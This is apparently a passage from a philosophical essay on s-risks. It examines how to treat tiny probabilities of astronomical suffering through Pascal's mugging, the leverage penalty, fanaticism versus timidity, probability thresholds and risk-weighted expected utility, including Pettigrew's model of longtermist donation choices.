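Rough estimates can also be far too high. Karnofsky (2011) argues in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* that when we estimate how much good an action does, we should adjust the estimate towards what we expected beforehand, and adjust it more if it is rough. For example, a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars isn't necessarily a better choice than an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

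*My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates* explains how Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging. Before hearing the mugger's claim, the target has a probability distribution, called a prior, for the value of an action. Here it is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims that handing over the money is worth x. This estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2x, so its error has a standard deviation of x.

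Bayes' rule combines the two by weighting each average by 1 divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The prior average of 0 has a weight of 1 and the claim has a weight of 1/x², so the adjusted value is

(0 × 1 + x × 1/x²) / (1 + 1/x²) = x/(1 + x²).

After the adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger can't make the offer more attractive by promising more.

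This result holds only if the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error's standard deviation were 1 for claims of any size, the adjusted value would be x/2, which grows without limit as x grows.

It also depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes very large values practically impossible from the start, giving a value above 10 a probability of less than one in 10²³. Ord and colleagues warn about such extreme figures because we can hardly be that sure that the bell curve is right.

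A prior with a heavier tail leads to a different result. The standard Cauchy distribution also has a single peak at 0, but the probability of a value above some large v falls only in proportion to 1/v, as in a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. With the same error as before, the adjusted values are:

| Claimed value | Adjusted value with a bell-curve prior | Adjusted value with a Cauchy prior |
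|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

The reason is that a heavy tail leaves a real chance that the claim is roughly right. If the tail has an index of α, the prior probability of a value around x falls as x^(−α). Multiplying this by x gives a contribution to the adjusted value that varies as

x × x^(−α) = x^(1−α).

With an index of 1, this contribution stays constant. With an index of about 0.67, as for war casualties, it grows roughly as the cube root of x, so a larger claim contributes more even after the adjustment. With an index of 1.5, it shrinks, but more slowly than with a bell curve.

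It is unclear which prior suits attempts to prevent s-risks. Most things people do have small effects, and nobody has a track record of preventing astronomical suffering. But if harms are heavy-tailed, the value of preventing them may be too. A heavy-tailed prior removes the guarantee that a larger claim is worth less, but it doesn't justify taking large claims at face value. Even the Cauchy prior cuts a claim of a million to less than 1.

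### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another way to resist a mugger who keeps raising the stakes. We can doubt that any one person could affect so many others, rather than doubting large values in general. The entry *Pascal's mugging* describes the resulting prior as a chance of roughly 1 in 10ⁿ that someone will be able to affect 10ⁿ people. If the mugger threatens ten times as many people, the threat becomes ten times less likely, so the expected number of victims stays the same.

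This leverage penalty is based on the idea that few people can have great influence over many others. If one person decides the fate of N others, someone who knows only that they are one of these N + 1 people has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the one who decides.

The penalty limits a person's chance of having influence, but it doesn't limit the chance of the event in the same way. In a lottery with a million tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, but the chance that somebody wins is 100%. Similarly, 10²⁰ beings could suffer because of a decision that nobody alive today has any part in, or, in a natural s-risk, without anyone deciding anything.

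Good evidence can also overcome the penalty. If the chance of affecting 10²⁰ people starts at 10⁻²⁰, twenty independent observations, each ten times more likely if the influence is real than if it isn't, would bring the odds to about even.

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, for five dollars. Anyone who penalizes the offer by dividing its probability by that number would apparently have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after seeing a miracle, because overcoming the penalty would take 10¹⁰⁰ observations. This is a serious objection to applying the penalty to imaginary offers, but a much weaker objection to applying it to s-risks, which involve far smaller numbers.

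A more ambitious version of the argument does affect the probability of the event. Suppose we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from all people who will ever live. If 10²⁰ people were going to live, we would be very unlikely to be among the first 100 billion, so our early position would be evidence against a huge future population and against any s-risk that needs one. This is a form of the doomsday argument, which many philosophers reject. The effect cancels out under the self-indication assumption, the rule behind Finnveden's estimate about alien civilizations, because a larger population also makes it more likely that we exist.

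### Which probability does each correction change?

The correction for unsound arguments applies to the probability of the s-risk, while the leverage penalty applies to one person's chance of affecting it. Karnofsky's adjustment applies to the estimated value of an action, which depends on the size of the harm and how much the action changes the probability of that harm.

In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million catastrophe contributes 10¹² units of expected suffering, and a research project prevents 10⁹ of them. If scepticism about large claims leads us to think the project is 10,000 times less effective, it prevents only 10⁵ units, but the risk still contributes 10¹². If we instead raise the probability of the catastrophe tenfold because the argument for the low figure might be unsound, the risk contributes 10¹³ units. Someone can accept both corrections and conclude that s-risks are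 more likely than they seem, but that any particular attempt to prevent one is less promising.

We can also apply Bayesian shrinkage to the probability itself if we have a prior for it. Suppose someone's prior estimate is 1 in 1,000,000, and a new, equally uncertain estimate is 1 in 100. If the uncertainty is about the order of magnitude, the natural compromise is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or 1 in 10,000. But we need some basis for the prior, and none of the published judgements provides one.

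### Robust and made-up probabilities

A low probability can be well supported. Ord and colleagues report that experts put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, and governments still spend large sums on assessing the danger. Astronomers can observe asteroids' positions and speeds and calculate their paths with well-tested theories of gravity. The same figure for s-risks would look just as precise, but one new argument about digital minds could reasonably change it a thousandfold.

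GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to treating two such probabilities alike, even after adjusting both for possible errors. On this view, we should be more hesitant to act when we are less certain of the reasoning behind a number, and a single probability doesn't show how certain we are of that reasoning.

Uncertainty about the probability can also raise expected suffering. Suppose we give equal weight to five views, on which the chance of an s-risk is 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰. The median is one in a million, but the average is about 1 in 500, which is 2,000 times higher. Calculating expected suffering requires the average, and 99% of that average comes from the most pessimistic view. Without that view, the average falls to about 1 in 40,000. Changing each of the other four probabilities by a factor of ten would change the original average by at most about a tenth.

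If we don't know how much weight to give each view, the probability could be anywhere from one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) to one in a hundred (10⁻²). Correcting for unsound arguments can't narrow this range much. If the case for rarity has a 1% to 30% chance of being unsound, and the probability of an s-risk in that case is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻², the correction adds between 10⁻¹⁰ and 3 × 10⁻³. The correction is a good reply to someone who is confident that the probability is one in a trillion, but it doesn't determine what probability they should use instead.

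Karnofsky's adjustment becomes less definite too, because an action's estimated value depends on the same uncertain probability. The leverage penalty doesn't use the probability of an s-risk, so it is unaffected, but it also can't help us choose between estimates of one in a hundred and one in ten billion.

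## Is it rational to ignore a risk because its probability is tiny?

Even if the chance of an s-risk is only one in ten billion, its expected harm may outweigh any ordinary harm, because expected value multiplies that chance by the size of the catastrophe. Many people distrust the calculation for this reason, but anyone who rejects it must accept something else that is hard to believe.

### Pascal's mugging

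The best-known example of the problem comes from *Pascal's mugging*, a 2007 blog post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. Nobody could write this number out in full. Even the vastly smaller 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion threes. But a short formula defines 3↑↑↑↑3, so the threat is hardly more complicated than one against a thousand people. Anyone who judges a claim's probability by its simplicity will therefore not lower the probability nearly enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky didn't think he had a satisfactory solution.

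In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. The promise is worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

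The case for preventing s-risks can have the same form, but it differs in two ways. Bostrom's mugger can make his promised reward as large as he likes after hearing Pascal's probability, but nobody can enlarge an s-risk at will, because its size depends on how many minds the available matter and energy can support. The mugger's word is also the only evidence for his powers, and he has an obvious reason to lie. The evidence for s-risks is thin too, but it includes real mechanisms, such as those behind factory farming and slavery.

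Bayesian shrinkage and the leverage penalty deal with Pascal's muggers by lowering the estimated expected value. It is harder to decide what to do if a tiny chance of a vast harm remains after all such corrections.

### A chain of worsening risks

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every answer to this question has a serious drawback. In its main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

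We can build the same kind of chain for harms. It starts with the certainty that a million people will suffer for a year. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of victims by a thousand. A 99% chance that a billion people suffer seems clearly worse than the certainty that a million do, and each later step seems worse than the one before for the same reason. If every step is worse, then after 1,375 steps, a roughly one-in-a-million chance of a vast harm is worse than the certain suffering of a million people. With more steps, the probability could be as low as we like.

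There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept the conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. For harms, this means that for any harm and any probability, however tiny, some finite harm is so large that a chance that small of suffering it is worse than suffering the first harm for certain. The second is timidity, the view that at some step in the chain, no increase in the harm could make up for a slightly lower probability. The third is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

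Multiplying the harm by a thousand at each step makes the chain persuasive, but the harm soon becomes too large to be physically possible. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and after only 26 steps the harm has grown by a factor of 10⁷⁸, while its probability is still 77%. Someone could therefore accept every physically possible step without reaching a tiny probability. Letting the harm grow by only 5% at each step avoids this problem.

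| Step | Probability | Harm, growing a thousandfold per step | Harm, growing 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 26 | 77% | 10⁷⁸ | 3.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 10³⁰⁰ | 130 |
| 459 | 1% | 10¹³⁷⁷ | 5 billion |
| 1,375 | One in a million | 10⁴¹²⁵ | 10²⁹ |

A harm 10²⁹ times larger than the first is still enormous, but people who write about s-risks do discuss harms in that range. This chain is less compelling because it is less obvious that 5% more suffering outweighs a 1% lower chance of it. But most people would probably accept that trade when the probability is high, and they would then have to explain why they refuse it when the probability is low.

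### What each way out costs

Someone who gives up transitivity can agree that every step is worse than the last and still prefer the final gamble to the certain harm at the start. But they can be exploited. If they hold the final gamble, they will pay a cent to move back one step, since that is better, and another cent for each further step until they reach the certain harm. They will then pay a cent to swap it for the final gamble. After 1,376 trades, they hold the same gamble as before and have lost 13.76 euros. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but think their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

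Suppose a sum of money could either relieve some existing suffering or remove the chance of an s-risk. If we spend it on removing the s-risk, the existing suffering is certain to continue. A reckless person will still choose to remove the s-risk, however small its probability, provided it would involve enough suffering.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness also conflicts with the very plausible principle that a gamble cannot be worse than every one of its possible outcomes. Suppose a gamble carries a 1/2 chance of a first harm, a 1/4 chance of a second, a 1/8 chance of a third, and so on without end. Each harm is so much larger than the one before that a reckless person would rather suffer the smaller harm for certain than face the small chance of the larger one. They must then judge the gamble worse than every one of its possible outcomes, so they will be relieved however it turns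 out. Kosonen explains in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) that gambles of this kind can lead someone to pay 50 dollars to rule out a future trade that they could simply have declined.

Reckless people must also consider any chance of infinite suffering worse than the certainty of any finite amount, because they think a large enough finite harm can make up for any reduction in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything looking for a way to create infinite value, although they are almost sure that none exists. In the corresponding case for suffering, a civilization would spend nearly everything guarding against infinite suffering and leave ordinary misery unrelieved.

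Timidity avoids these results, but Beckstead and Thomas argue against it without asking anyone to accept a much smaller payoff at any step. Their example is about saving lives, but the argument works equally well for suffering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 1,000 people suffer, split into a main branch of 9.9% and a small branch of 0.1%. At each step, ten times as many people suffer in the main branch and one person fewer suffers in the small one. Each step seems clearly worse, since it multiplies the victims by ten in 99 out of 100 bad cases and spares one person in the remaining case. After 1,000 steps, nobody suffers in the small branch and 10¹⁰⁰³ people suffer in the main one. If every step made things worse, a 9.9% chance of this outcome is worse than a 10% chance that 1,000 people suffer. Someone whose timidity applies here must deny this, and so must say that at least one of the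 thousand steps did not make things worse.

### The best defence of recklessness

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, is more plausible than the alternatives. He first questions the intuition against it. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their sense that a one-in-a-billion chance can't matter is poor evidence against recklessness.

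Wilkinson's strongest arguments start from the idea that events we can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy, shouldn't change which of our options is better. Kosonen gives a simple version about gains, which we can restate for harms. Suppose we have to choose between one person suffering for certain and a 20% chance that six people suffer. On a distant planet, the number of people who suffer is also uncertain. It is zero in the same 20% of cases in which our gamble would harm six people, and otherwise it is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five. Adding the two planets together gives these probabilities:

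| Total number who suffer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If we choose the certain harm | 20% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| If we choose the gamble | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 20% |

The only difference is that the gamble moves 4% of the probability from one victim to six, so it is worse by stochastic dominance, the principle that shifting probability from a better outcome to a worse one makes a gamble worse. If the distant planet is irrelevant to our choice, the gamble is also worse when we leave the planet out. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 people suffering is worse than one person suffering for certain, and this holds for any smaller probability if the number of victims is large enough. Expected value theory gives the same ranking, but the argument doesn't rely on it.

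Kosonen also describes a weakness in the argument. In gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, stochastic dominance contradicts the principle that distant uncertainty is irrelevant. We can avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to distant events that are statistically independent of our options. A different example shows that this narrower principle still leads to recklessness, but its supporters need a reason to accept it but not the general one. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

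Most of these arguments also apply to losses if we swap "better" and "worse", with two important differences. First, Kosonen mentions a related proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, in which similar principles imply only that recklessness is true of gains or of losses. Someone could therefore be reckless about suffering and timid about happiness, or the reverse. Second, timidity is easier to defend for gains. A person might get bored after a million happy years, so further years might add little. It's much harder to believe that extra victims matter less because many others are already suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms.

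### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

The most direct way to be timid is to set a probability threshold and ignore anything below it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always maximize expected value will sometimes needlessly end up poor or near death.

In one of Monton's examples, someone with 1,000 days left to live can stake 999 of them on a game. They toss a coin until it lands heads, up to 999 times, and win 2ⁿ days if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible number of tosses adds one day to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings equal the 999 days staked. Yet the player has a 7 in 8 chance of being left with fewer than ten days. We live only once and don't make enough such choices for the rare wins to make up for the losses.

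Wilkinson replies that morality is different, because many people make choices that affect the world, and the results of those choices can average out. This reply is weaker for s-risks. If a million people each remove a separate one-in-a-million danger, they will prevent one disaster on average. But if they all work on the same one-in-a-million s-risk, they will almost certainly prevent nothing.

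The philosopher Nicholas Smith also defends ignoring tiny probabilities. He argues that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so they should be free to ignore any possibility whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson objects that the cut-off would then need a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below some small number, they may also ignore probabilities up to twice that number, then three times, and eventually any probability at all.

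Barrington (2022) presents four objections to thresholds in *Deontological decision theory*. Most of the examples involve absolute duties, such as never killing civilians, but Barrington argues that the problems affect every theory that ignores small probabilities.

The first problem is that whether we may ignore a risk can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. A commander wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing 100 civilians. He can't ignore this chance, so he must not fire. A second commander's missile has the same chance of going astray, but would then be equally likely to kill 99 people in one building or 101 in another. Each outcome has a probability of 0.2%, so the second commander may ignore both and fire.

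Ignoring all risks below a threshold also means ignoring the differences between them. A doctor who ignores risks under 1 in 500,000 will see no difference between a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 in a million chance. Similarly, someone who ignores the small chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work should be equally willing to drive a car that would set off all the world's nuclear weapons if it hit someone. This objection is especially serious for s-risks, because a threshold makes the size of a catastrophe irrelevant even when it could be the main reason for caution.

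Finally, ignoring a possibility for one purpose can distort other choices. Barrington imagines someone who wants to play the trumpet at night and ignores the 1 in 365 chance that a housemate is home. A friend then offers the trumpeter a bet that pays a billion dollars if the housemate is home and loses one cent if he isn't. The trumpeter has to decline, having already treated the housemate being home as impossible. Changing the probability below which possibilities are ignored whenever a new option appears would avoid some of these results, but it could also reverse someone's preference between two options that haven't changed.

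### Many small pathways

The missile example has a close parallel in the case for s-risks. Suppose there are a thousand independent ways in which an s-risk could come about, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and we ignore anything below 10⁻⁸. We will then ignore all of them. But the probability that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a hundred times the threshold.

The Center for Reducing Suffering relies on this kind of addition when it argues that s-risks are too probable to ignore. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, people could still spread factory farming through space, or an authoritarian government could lock in oppression. Other pathways may depend on technologies nobody has thought of yet. Civilization would have to avoid all of these pathways to avoid an s-risk.

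This works even if the pathways aren't fully independent. Suppose all thousand require large-scale settlement of space, which has a 1% chance, and each has a 10⁻⁷ chance if that settlement happens. The total is still about one in a million. A shared requirement lowers the total a lot only if the pathways tend to occur together. For example, if they all depended on a discovery with a 10⁻⁸ chance, and each had a 10% chance after that discovery, the total could not exceed 10⁻⁸.

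But a long list of pathways doesn't by itself show that the total probability is high. We could split a one-in-a-million danger into a thousand pathways, each with a chance of 10⁻⁹, and the total would still be one in a million. If we instead gave every pathway we can imagine a probability of at least 10⁻⁹, we could raise the total just by imagining more. So the argument needs distinct pathways and some basis for the probability of each.

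Beckstead and Thomas describe a version of discounting that works better when there are many pathways. We rank all outcomes from worst to best and set aside those at the extreme ends, rather than looking at each outcome separately. We set aside a bad outcome only if the total probability of something at least that bad is below the threshold. If the thousand pathways are equally bad, that total is 10⁻⁶ for each of them, so they all count. If they differ in severity, we set aside only the worst ten and count the other 990. The outcomes we set aside can still break ties, so the doctor will choose the safer vaccine and the driver the ordinary car.

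However, risks below the threshold can only break ties. The driver would choose the car wired to the nuclear weapons if it were slightly more comfortable. And if the harm is heavy-tailed, the worst ten pathways might account for most of the expected suffering. Beckstead and Thomas add that near the threshold, a chance of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year would count as no worse than a very slightly higher chance of one person suffering for an hour. They consider this view untenable.

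Another alternative, which Kosonen mentions, is to rule out only what we know won't happen. This could explain why Pascal should keep his wallet, if he knows that the mugger has no magic powers. It would also let us take a well-supported one-in-a-billion chance seriously, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning, because we don't know before the draw that the ticket will lose. But it wouldn't let us dismiss s-risks unless we knew that none would happen, and neither the historical record nor the argument from incentives gives us that knowledge.

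### A limit on how bad things can be

We could instead keep every probability and put a limit on how much any outcome can count. As an illustration, let S units of suffering count as

B × S/(S + B),

where B is the limit. Amounts far below B count almost in full, and no amount counts for more than B. If B is 10¹², then 10⁶ units count as about 10⁶, 10¹² units count as half of 10¹², and 10¹⁸ units count as just under 10¹².

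Without a limit, a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁸ units is as bad as 10¹² units for certain. With this limit, the chance counts as about 10⁶ units and the certain harm as 5 × 10¹¹, so the certain harm is 500,000 times worse. But Kosonen notes that a very high limit can still lead to conclusions that seem fanatical.

A low limit makes the ranking of two options depend on the scale of the harms, which Wilkinson considers a serious problem. With the same limit of 10¹², a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million units of harm is about a thousand times worse than one unit for certain. If we multiply both harms by 10¹², the certain harm becomes about 500 times worse than the gamble.

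It can also make us nearly indifferent to enormous increases in suffering. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year in the first gamble and 10⁸⁰ in the second. If it lands tails, one person has one enjoyable day in the first and two in the second. If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people is close enough to the limit, the second gamble counts as better because of the extra enjoyable day.

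How much a new harm counts also depends on how much suffering there is elsewhere. If B is 10¹², an extra 10¹² units of suffering count as 5 × 10¹¹ when there is no other suffering, but as only about a million when the universe already contains 10¹⁵ units. So preventing an s-risk could be nearly pointless because animals on distant planets have suffered for billions of years.

This last effect makes improbable cases matter a great deal again, which the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that the rest of the universe contains 10¹⁵ units of suffering and a 1% chance that it contains none. The 1% chance then accounts for more than 99.9% of our reason to prevent the extra harm. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with the inhabitants of a utopia. The limit implies that they should help only a few people, in case an unlikely conspiracy theory about their history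 is true, instead of helping everyone alive.

### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) keep expected value theory but deny that it requires Pascal to pay. The mugger draws attention to only one remote possibility, that paying will bring a huge reward. But another stranger might give Pascal the same reward for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out and he should keep his wallet.

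This reply depends on symmetry, not on how small the probabilities are. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal shouldn't ignore the tiny effect of his driving on the climate, because driving is more likely to make things worse than better. They also think he shouldn't ignore the danger that the mugger will knock him out. The chance of this happening in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping back lowers that chance in every one of them.

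Yudkowsky had already objected that the cancellation would have to be exact. For an s-risk of 10³⁰ units with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, an opposite possibility that was 0.1% less likely would leave a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ × 10³⁰ = 10¹² units. Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's promise need not tip the balance in his favour, because someone with magic powers would be unlikely to need a wallet, so his request for one is evidence against his story.

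Nothing can cancel out an s-risk in a sum of expected suffering, because even a perfectly happy future adds only zero. But the possible effects of an action can cancel each other out. Whether someone has cake or ice cream for dessert could conceivably lead to an s-risk through some long chain of events, but we have no reason to think that one dessert is more dangerous than the other.

Deliberate attempts to prevent s-risks are different, since they usually rely on a particular mechanism. For example, a reliable test for suffering in digital minds would help owners who want to avoid causing it. An extortionist could misuse the test to make threats more convincing, but this harm need not exactly equal the benefit. The balance is less clear for work on AI alignment, which could make an AI less indifferent to suffering but also make a near miss more likely. So we have to check case by case whether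 there is an offsetting risk. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some tiny risks to future people do cancel, but they leave the argument for another occasion.

### How small is too small?

People often guard against very small risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the failure almost never causes a fatal crash, so the chance that one brings down any given flight is well below one in a million. Airlines still train pilots for engine failure, and pilots plan for it before each take-off. Governments also pay for asteroid surveys. Few people would call these precautions examples of Pascal's mugging.

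Some of these precautions make sense because the risks add up. If crossing a road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of causing an injury, someone who does it every day for 50 years has about a 14% chance of being injured. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to matter. But fastening a seatbelt takes only a second, so they don't show how much we should give up to reduce such a risk.

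The puzzle therefore arises only for probabilities well below one in a million. There is no sharp boundary, but 10⁻¹⁰ is plausibly low enough and 10⁻²⁰ clearly is. Drescher's guess of 0.1–10% for an s-risk is far above this range. To put the probability of an s-risk below 10⁻¹⁰, a sceptic would have to give less than a one-in-a-million chance to the view that it is 1 in 10,000. Such a low figure is easier to defend for one detailed scenario, or for an s-risk involving close to the most suffering physically possible.

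The difference one person makes to a risk can also be tiny. If a million people together lower the probability of an s-risk by one in a million, each lowers it by 10⁻¹² on average. If they all ignored probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, each could decide to stop, even though their combined effect is well above that threshold. Similarly, a voter's chance of deciding a large national election can be below one in a million, but many people still think it is worth voting. We can estimate that chance from opinion polls and past results, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check whether a piece of s-risk research changes the probability by 10⁻¹², by much more, or not at all.

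## Does aversion to risk give the worst outcomes more weight?

Ignoring tiny probabilities makes s-risks matter less than expected value implies, but risk aversion might make them matter more. Many people prefer a safe, decent result to a gamble with a slightly better average, and we might expect them to worry most about the worst futures. How much more they should worry depends on the kind of risk aversion they have.

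### Weighting outcomes by rank

The best-developed theory of this kind of caution is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 species rather than 49, but it seems reasonable to choose the certain 49.

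Buchak's theory ranks an option's possible outcomes from the worst, u₁, to the best. It starts with the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, and so on. The function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², Sheila's even chance of 100 species is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she takes the 49.

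When r(p) = p², the value of a gamble is the average of the worse result from two independent plays. A worst outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁶ counts if it comes up in either play, so its weight is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)², or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A best outcome with the same probability counts only if it comes up in both, so its weight is 10⁻¹².

For someone who considers only suffering, this changes little. A one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁸ units of suffering now counts as 2 × 10¹² units instead of 10¹². If the chance were one in a trillion, the catastrophe would count as 2 × 10⁶ units, and a certain harm of 10¹² would still be 500,000 times worse. If r(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, the weight of the worst outcome rises by a factor of at most k. Moderate risk aversion of this kind therefore can't make an s-risk matter if it is far too improbable to matter in expectation.

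Risk aversion has a far larger effect on a very unlikely paradise, whose weight falls by a factor of a million. The disaster now counts two million times as much as before relative to an equally unlikely paradise. Risk aversion therefore matters most when we ask whether the good futures make up for the bad ones.

More extreme functions can give the worst outcome more weight. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which also meets Buchak's conditions, a worst outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁶ gets a weight of 10⁻³. But someone with this attitude to risk would pay 1,000 euros to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million euros, and few people would call that attitude moderate.

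One can also be risk-averse within expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the theory doesn't require an outcome with twice the welfare to have twice the utility. If S units of suffering counted as S^1.5, for example, the one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than the certain harm with the same expected suffering. This extra weight keeps growing with the size of the catastrophe, unlike the extra weight in Buchak's theory. A drawback is that one more victim counts for more when many others are already suffering.

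Buchak's theory has a different drawback. It violates the sure-thing principle, which implies that cases in which two options have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes a standard example. With r(p) = p², a certain benefit of 1 beats a gamble that gives 10 with a 1% chance, nothing with a 1% chance, and 1 otherwise, because the gamble is worth only 0.981. If both options instead give nothing in the 98% of cases where they both gave 1, the order reverses, because a 1% chance of 10 is worth 0.001 and a 2% chance of 1 is worth only 0.0004.

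### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies the theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure humanity has a long future and to make it good. His model has four possible futures. In the best, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily happy lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number of people live in constant pain for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. In the third, humanity goes extinct within a century. The fourth is a middling future that is either shorter or much less happy than the best one.

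One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. Pettigrew assumes that a year of the worst pain is as bad as a year of such happiness is good. The last three columns show how much each future contributes to the overall value, first in ordinary expectation and then with r(p) = pᵏ.

| Future | Value | Probability | Expected value | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
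| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Early extinction | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | 150 | 199 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² | −2 × 10¹² |
| Total | | | 9.9 × 10¹³ | −1.1 × 10¹² | −1.9 × 10¹² |

The happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, and outweighs it by the same factor in ordinary expectation. With k = 2, the miserable future instead outweighs the happy one 2,000 to 1, mostly because the happy future's weight falls sharply.

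Pettigrew then imagines a donor with three options. A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity, raises that probability by the same amount. The donor can also do nothing. Either gift changes the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion to their original values.

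The Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value. It adds about a billion happy life-years, while saving a hundred young children with the same money would add about 7,000. But Pettigrew finds that the order reverses for a donor with k above 1.5, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last. The reversal actually begins at about k = 1.41. This level of caution is not extreme, since at k = 1.5 Sheila would accept about 35 species for certain in place of the even chance of 100.

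Pettigrew doesn't recommend donating to end humanity. He expects many readers to find the result absurd and infer that one of the premises is wrong. They may reject the longtermist's account of value, or the idea that the right act depends only on how good its consequences are. Pettigrew doesn't take a position on which conclusion to draw, but he hopes people will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions.

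### How robust is the result?

For k of 1.5 or more, Pettigrew's ranking doesn't depend on the initial probability of extinction, or on whether a donation changes that probability by one in 10 million or one in a hundred. Art and science might make the happy future better than its pleasures alone do, but a donor with k = 1.5 still prefers the Quiet End Foundation if they make that future up to 2.5 times as good, and a donor with k = 1.6 still prefers it if they make that future 8 times as good.

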